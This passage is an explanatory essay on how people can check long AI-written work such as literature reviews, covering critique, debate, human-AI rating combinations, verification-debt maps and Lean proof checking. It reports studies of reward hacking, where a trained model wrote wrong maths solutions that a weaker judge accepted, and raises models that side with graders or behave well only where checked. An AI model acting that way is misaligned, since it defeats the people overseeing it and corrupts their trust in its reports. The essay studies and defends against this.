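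Critiques should work well for errors on the page, such as a claim about memory that cites a study of alertness. Omissions are harder, but critics can find some of them. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, the critic correctly points out that a summary should have mentioned that the story takes place in a video game. That critic could compare the summary with the whole story, but it would have to search the whole field to find what is missing from the night-shift review. The errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, but no person was working with those reviewers. The claim that critiques help people less with a literature review's omissions than with its errors therefore still rests mostly on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

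In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people who used it did no better than CriticGPT alone. People did better with CriticGPT than without it, but it's less clear what they added to its work.

To measure whether critics and judges find the real flaws, researchers need long answers in which experts have marked the errors. Such labels are slow and expensive to produce. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that most experiments have therefore tested only whether judges reach the right verdict. But a judge can correctly reject an answer for a bad reason, and may then accept the next flawed one.

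*FindTheFlaws* provides five collections of answers with expert labels. For one of them, experts in law, surgery and Lojban assessed over 4,800 sentences one by one, about as many as in ten 10,000-word literature reviews.

When the team tested people and models on these collections, a clinician working alone identified the specific error in 34% of flawed medical answers, while the best model identified it in 80%. People and models both did worst on arguments that were right about whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. Human experts identified the flaw in 26% of these, and the best model in 40%. These scores are rough because another AI model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and even the experts often disagreed about the programming arguments. Literature reviews can easily reach a correct conclusion for faulty reasons too. If night work does harm memory,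 a judge may accept a review that reaches this conclusion from studies of alertness.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. They expected honest debaters to have an advantage because it should be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

In a debate about the night-shift review, one model would defend the review and another would attack it. The attacker could win by pointing out the missing long-term study, and the graduate could easily confirm that the study exists and the review doesn't cite it. Debate can therefore turn an omission into a claim that someone can check. But the defender might reply that the study's memory test was too crude to detect any harm. The graduate can't settle this without knowing how well the test works, and the debate was supposed to make that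 kind of knowledge unnecessary.

Early results on debate depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about stories. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when only the debaters could read the story. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' mistakes with a single adviser to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. In 2024, experiments with AI judges gave mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Unlike a dispute about what happened in a story, a dispute about how to weigh two conflicting studies can't be settled by quoting a single passage.

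Carro and colleagues tested debate on people with little knowledge of the subject. In five experiments, 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started with a false belief about the general topic. In one experiment, participants read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another, they questioned a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When the researchers combined several people's answers after a debate and weighted them by confidence, accuracy reached 65.3%.

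This is good evidence that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it beats a single adviser, because the debate group happened to start lower and had more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the final nine-point difference could easily be due to chance.

People could also have done much better by trusting an AI's answers. Five commercial models answered the same questions without a debate and got 85% to 93% right. Researchers want to use debate when nobody knows whether the model is trustworthy, but that is also when the benefit of debate is hardest to measure.

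Experiments with AI judges show more clearly when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another support or criticise it. This raised the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. This pattern is plausible but not established, because the study tested only five combinations. It supports the idea that judges must be able to check the disputed points.

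The method in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the two models change their answers. The models look for the crux, the specific point that causes their disagreement, and either reach agreement or leave that point to the judge. On difficult exam questions, AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. The method assumes that both models are honest, and if they agree on a wrong answer, the judge will probably accept it. If neither model had come across the long-term study, for example, they would not disagree about it.

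Debate may also help when a model judge supplies the reward in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with an automatic answer check as the reward gave 77.3%.

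The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, because otherwise the critic won almost every time by writing more. Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research among the tasks that most need debate, but a critic might need more than 150 words to explain a flaw in the night-shift review's synthesis.

### Combining human and AI ratings

People and AI can also judge separately, with a rule for whose verdict to use. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were more accurate (71.3% compared with 60.5%). Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

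The researchers then tried different ways to help people with the difficult sentences. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* had warned earlier in 2025 that people might always defer to an AI that gave them an answer with a persuasive explanation. Something like this happened when people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. They did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. A short debate made little difference either way. Showing people only search results and quotations helped where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong, bringing the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

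This is probably the strongest evidence that people and AI can judge better together than either alone, because the task was realistic and the AI was already better than the people. If the night-shift review's 300 claims were like these sentences, the AI alone would misjudge about 37 and the combination about 26. People would have to check only about 44 claims, but each claim would need several people to check it.

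In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. Combining the verdicts still helped, bringing accuracy to 90.3%.

Shi and colleagues found it harder to combine verdicts on their wider range of tasks. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and groups of three people on 62.5%, but they often made different mistakes. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored 78.0%. Even when the researchers picked the best of their rules for each case after seeing the results, it scored on average 0.3 points lower than whichever of the two was better alone.

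People's errors still correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than two models' errors did with each other (0.60). A person may therefore be a more useful second judge than another model, as long as they form an opinion before seeing the AI's.

### A test for long reviews

In most of these experiments, people judged one sentence, one answer or a short summary, and each item had a known correct verdict. A convincing test for literature reviews would combine sandwiching with planted errors. Specialists would start with good reviews of about 10,000 words. In some, they would misquote a source, distort the synthesis or remove a major study, and they would leave the others intact for comparison.

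Four groups of graduates from neighbouring fields would then judge the reviews. One group would have only the sources and a search engine, and another would also see an AI's verdict. The third would get the AI's critique, and the fourth would read a debate. Critique and debate would have to produce more accurate judgments than simply believing the AI's verdict, including on reviews where that verdict was confident and wrong. Judges would also have to name the flaw, since they might reject a flawed review for the wrong reason.

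Suppose 20% of graduates notice the removed study without help and 50% notice it with a good method. The test would need about 39 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the 156 people in the four groups each spent eight hours on a review, the total would be about 1,250 hours. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers spent around 1,700 hours.

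## When can people rely on long AI work that nobody has fully checked?

The researcher who ordered the night-shift review can't wait for a test of how best to judge it. A full check takes 30 hours and could still miss an omission, so most people who use a text like this will rely on a partial check. That check can be more useful if the AI system delivers more than the 10,000-word text itself.

### Work that arrives ready for checking

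The researcher could ask for a table that links each of the 300 claims to its source. One row might look like this, with an invented study:

| Claim in the review | Source | Supporting passage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three night shifts in a row impair memory. | A study of 64 warehouse workers, page 5 | "Mean reaction time rose from 281 to 334 milliseconds after the third night." | The specialist read page 5 on 2 December. Not supported, because the test measures alertness. |

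The checker no longer has to find the passage. If this cuts the time per claim from six minutes to two, the full check takes 10 hours instead of 30. A program can also search each source for the quoted words and detect invented quotations in seconds.

The status column has to record who checked the claim and how. Finding the quotation in the source with a program is weaker evidence than having a specialist read the page, and a model's own "checked" beside its claims is very weak evidence. The model also chooses which passage to quote, so it can quote a sentence that supports the claim and leave out the limitation that follows. When Claude misused the figures on Dutch farms, the figures were correct, and a row that quoted only those figures would have looked correct too. For the claims that matter most, the checker still needs to read the text around the passage.

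The researcher can't use the table to find missing studies, because it has rows only for what the review contains. To look for them, the researcher can ask for a record of the search, with the databases, the date, the exact search words and everything the system found but left out. People who write systematic reviews already keep such records. Suppose the AI system searched for works that mention both "night shift" and "memory", found 640, cited 120 and gave a reason for excluding each of the other 520. At ten seconds each, the researcher could read the reasons in about an hour and a half.

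If the largest long-term study is on the exclusion list, with the reason "found no effect", even a newcomer can see that something is wrong. If it isn't on the list, a specialist may notice that the search terms left out "cognition", which many authors use instead of "memory", and run the search again. Readers might miss either sign, but without a record of the search terms and exclusions, they would have no sign of the omission to check.

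### Verification debt and the dependency map

*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) proposes a more ambitious record. It defines verification debt as the checking still needed before people can rely on a claim, method or result. A claim with verification debt may well be true. The debt starts when somebody uses an unchecked idea to support another claim or a decision, not while a researcher is only considering it. If the idea is wrong, the mistake does more damage with every further step that depends on it.

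To track the debt, they suggest a map of the research, which they call a topology. Its six kinds of element are questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. Arrows show how the elements are related, such as whether a source supports or contradicts a claim. The map also records whether a person or an AI system proposed each element, whether anyone has checked it, and if so, who and when. A gate blocks an important decision until someone has checked everything it depends on or an accountable person has explicitly accepted the remaining debt.

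Part of a map for the night-shift review could run like this:

1. The question is whether night work harms memory.
2. The AI system assumes that reaction-time tests measure memory.
3. Forty claims in the review rest on this assumption.
4. They lead to an outcome, which is that the researcher should use a reaction-time test in the next experiment.
5. A gate stands between that outcome and the order for the equipment.

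Comparing the 40 claims with their sources wouldn't reveal the assumption, but the map shows it, and the work can't pass the gate until the specialist has reviewed it. If the specialist rejects the assumption, the arrows on the map show that the 40 claims need another look.

The proposal should help most with claim support, because Celik and Al-Hashimi insist that attaching a paper to a claim establishes nothing until someone has read the paper. Trying to read each paper would also expose references that don't exist. The map should help somewhat with synthesis, because it can show, for example, that several claims support one another in a circle or that ten apparent confirmations come from the same source. It does little for coverage, since it contains only what somebody put into it. The search record is more useful there. The gates help with usefulness at least by requiring the researcher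 to decide what the review is for.

All of this is untested. Celik and Al-Hashimi present it as propositions for others to test, and suggest measuring how many serious errors people catch with a map and how long the map takes to maintain. They also warn that a polished diagram can make a weak argument seem authoritative, and that a record of a check can hide that the check was careless. AI agents could draw the map, but experts would then have to check the map as well.

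Ma proposes a similar map of claims and evidence, and adds that an author can hide the hard part of an argument inside one large, vague element. His prototype warns the user when a claim marked as supported has nothing supporting it, but the reviewer still has to judge whether any support given is good.

### What a proof checker can replace

Expert readers can't check mathematics as fast as AI can produce it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems the model had tried at about 4,000. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

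People may not have to read everything. About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. Someone writes the theorem in Lean as a formal statement, then writes the proof as a series of steps. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from what came before by fixed logical rules, so a single invalid step makes the proof fail.

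OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Proof checkers are designed to catch this kind of mistake, but none of the three manuscripts had Lean code. The two dependent papers are an example of verification debt, since each inherited a flaw from a result that nobody had finished checking. By 10 October, another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

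One paper in the release takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement of this theorem is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library. Once the proof has passed the checker, a mathematician can find out whether the theorem is true by reading those nine lines instead of the 199 pages.

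### What mathematicians still have to judge

Someone has to read those nine lines, because the checker can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. A version that uses Lean's natural numbers looks right at first glance, but it is false because those numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts this version as a statement, though no proof of it could pass.

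A slip in the other direction would be worse. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true because no such number exists. A one-line proof would then pass without proving anything about Fermat's Last Theorem.

The formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 (13%) where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it covered the conjecture. Xena has no reason to think that the other formal statements are wrong, but as of November nobody had systematically compared them all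 with the papers.

Some formal statements are much longer than nine lines. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom used an AI system to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions in its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. An expert who checks them must still read a long AI-written text, although it is far shorter than the proof.

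Running the check can itself take a lot of work. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. Lean itself has also had a soundness bug, a kind of fault that can cause it to accept a false proof.

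People also have to judge whether a theorem is interesting, explains anything or leads to further mathematics. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*), and the company plans to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding the major results. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that a rushed effort would be more likely to do lasting damage than good.

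### Why a literature review has no proof checker

Ma points out that research outside mathematics has no equivalent of a formal proof. A step in Lean either passes or fails, whereas a study of warehouse workers can support a claim about memory strongly, weakly or only on certain assumptions. If someone translated the night-shift review into formal logic, a computer could confirm that its conclusion follows from its premises. But someone would still have to check premises such as "these 120 works represent the evidence fairly".

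Omissions also affect proofs and literature reviews differently. If a proof lacks a necessary step, the checker rejects it. Once a proof is complete, no later discovery can make it invalid, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more. But adding a study to a literature review can undermine its conclusion. "Night work harms memory" may be a fair reading of 120 studies and a poor reading of the same 120 plus the largest long-term study. So a checker that worked only on the review's text could never certify its conclusion, however good it was at logic.

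### Judging the process instead of the output

When people can't check a text, they often look at where it came from. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it, though most real judgements mix the two. In his example, a reader of a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics, or can consider the reputation of the professors who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it.

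They also affect each other. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. Those qualities are good evidence only if Bob couldn't have invented such a story. A literature review with 120 neatly formatted references used to be decent evidence that its author had spent weeks in the library. An AI system can now produce one in minutes, so the references are weaker evidence of that work.

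In Carlsmith's other example, a manager's checks of an employee's code may be good enough to catch honest mistakes but not bugs that the employee is trying to hide. If the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding anything, the ordinary checks are enough. People usually have such reasons with human colleagues but have fewer with AI systems, and the evidence that training can teach models to side with their grader gives some reason for caution.

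For the night-shift review, evidence about the process could include where the system searched, whether it opened the sources or worked from abstracts, and whether a separate model tried to refute the draft. But the most natural evidence is how the system's earlier reviews turned out.

### How much is a track record worth?

Suppose specialists have fully checked 20 earlier reviews by the same system and found no serious errors. This is encouraging, but a system that made serious errors in 14% of its reviews would still have about a 5% chance of such a record (0.86²⁰). To rule out an error rate of 5% as strongly as 20 clean reviews rule out 14%, the specialists would need about 60 clean reviews, which would take 1,800 hours to check at 30 hours each. A developer or a large institution could do this much checking and share the results, but a single researcher couldn't.

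The calculation also assumes that the specialists find every serious error. Suppose 20% of the system's reviews, or an average of four in every 20, omit an important study, and a specialist notices such an omission 30% of the time. Specialists would then find an omission in only 6% of reviews, and the chance that they would find none in 20 reviews is 0.94²⁰, or 29%. A good record is therefore better evidence that the system doesn't invent references, which specialists can check in any index, than that it includes the important studies.

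Past accuracy also has to carry over to the new task. Carlsmith treats this as a question about how models generalise. If people can judge physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success on the second level is some evidence that the model will also do well on the third. The method assumes that the model isn't deliberately behaving well on the problems that people can check.

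If an AI has written 20 good reviews of drug trials, that is fairly good evidence that its next one will be good, because the studies are mostly recent and online and tend to measure similar things. The same record is much weaker evidence for a review of night-shift work and memory if some of the research is in old book chapters and the researchers disagree about which tests to use. The record also becomes somewhat less useful whenever the developer replaces the model.

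A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and finds out the next day whether it was right. After a year, people know how far to trust the forecasts, even if they don't understand the forecaster's methods. Literature reviews get no comparable test, and their omissions may never be discovered.

An institution that orders many reviews can create some of that feedback itself by fully checking one review in ten, chosen at random. Averaged over all the reviews, this takes three hours per review, the same as checking 30 claims in each. It can't show whether any particular one of the other nine is reliable, but it gives a specialist time to repeat the search and look for missing studies, which checking a sample of claims never involves. A colleague could also plant errors in some of the chosen reviews to find out how far to trust a check that finds no errors.

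### What institutions have decided

In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv handed part of the checking to others by requiring computer science review articles to pass peer review first. *Attention Authors* (2025) explains that the rule also covers position papers. According to techyes, arXiv described many of the reviews it had been receiving as "little more than annotated bibliographies". The complaint is about synthesis, which AI systems do worse than listing sources.

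*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) tested the reasoning behind the rule with two methods for detecting AI-written text. Such text was indeed more common in review papers than in other papers. But there are far more papers of other kinds, and an estimated total of almost six times as many of them were AI-generated. The rule therefore doesn't apply to most AI-generated papers, and it could halve the number of papers in one field, computers and society. It may still be sensible if reviews are harder to check than papers with experiments. The rule also relies on peer reviewers, who found about a third of the major errors in the BMJ's trial.

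A broader limit followed on 1 October 2026, and authors in every field may now submit only two papers a month (Gooding, 2026). *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's reasons. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

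This limit rations the moderators' attention regardless of quality, so it affects a careful author with three good papers as much as a careless one with three bad ones. But if the time for checking can't increase, a cap on the number of papers is one of the few ways to keep the total small enough to check.

Organisations that produce systematic reviews have mostly regulated how the reviews are done. In 2025 Cochrane published a joint position on AI with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which do similar work on social policy, health care and the environment. Authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. They remain responsible for the result, and must report any use in which the AI made or suggested a judgement. Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to use AI seems right, but the position doesn't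 specify how much evidence is enough.

### The case for relying on AI more

Some of the evidence is strong. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), Cao and colleagues describe otto-SR, a system that selects studies for a systematic review and extracts their data. In their tests, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the studies that belonged in a review, while pairs of human reviewers kept 81.7%. It was about as good as the reviewers at rejecting studies that didn't belong. Its data extraction was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for people.

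They then had otto-SR repeat and update a whole issue of Cochrane reviews, 12 in all. This took two days, and they estimate that people would have needed about 12 years of working time. In the median review, otto-SR wrongly excluded no studies and found two eligible ones that the original authors had probably missed. The updated analyses produced a new statistically significant result in two reviews, and in another review a previously significant result was no longer significant.

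The right comparison for an AI-written review is the work people actually do, which also has gaps. Systematic reviews take so long that many questions never get one. A doctor or engineer who refuses to use an imperfect AI review may instead rely on memory and the first few search results, which nobody has checked either.

However, these results don't transfer directly to the night-shift review. The Cochrane authors had already settled the questions and the criteria for including studies, so otto-SR had clear rules to apply and Cao and colleagues had an existing answer to compare with. A narrative review has no such rules or answer. AI tools have also done much worse at searching for studies from scratch than at selecting them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Clark and colleagues, 2025) collected earlier tests in which AI tools missed a median of 91% of the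 relevant studies when they did the searching. Those tools are now old, and current systems that search the web should do far better, but the contrast fits the rest of the evidence, in which AI does best where someone has already written down what counts as a correct answer.

### The same review for two purposes

How much checking is enough depends on how much harm a missed error would do, as in the rule for when delegating saves time. Suppose the night-shift review has a 10% chance of containing a decisive error, and a 30-hour check would catch half of such errors. One reader wants to know which papers to read first. Another manages a hospital and is deciding whether to change the night rota for 800 nurses.

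| | Choosing what to read | Changing the rota |
|---|---|---|
| Hours lost if the review has a decisive error | 5 | 5,000 |
| Average loss without a check | 0.5 hours | 500 hours |
| Average saving from the 30-hour check | 0.25 hours | 250 hours |

The first reader would spend 30 hours to save 15 minutes. They would do better to have a program confirm that the references exist and then start reading. Reading is also a check, because a reader who opens the papers will notice if they don't match the review.

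The 30-hour check is clearly worth it for the hospital, and so is further checking. If a second specialist spent 20 hours on an independent search and caught half of the remaining errors, that would save another 125 hours on average (0.05 × 0.5 × 5,000). If a bad rota leads to mistakes with patients, the harm goes beyond lost hours.

Whether people can recover from a mistake matters too. Carlsmith notes that when flawed AI research makes a training run fail, the developers can try again, but they may not get a second chance after a flawed assessment of whether a dangerous model is safe. The hospital could lower its stakes by trying the new rota on one ward for three months, and it would then need less certainty from the review.

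The manager also needs only part of the review to be right. In Celik and Al-Hashimi's terms, only the claims that the rota depends on have to pass the gate. Comparing 25 such claims with their sources would take two and a half hours, at six minutes each. A specialist should spend most of the remaining time looking for studies that the review left out, especially any with findings that conflict with the review's.
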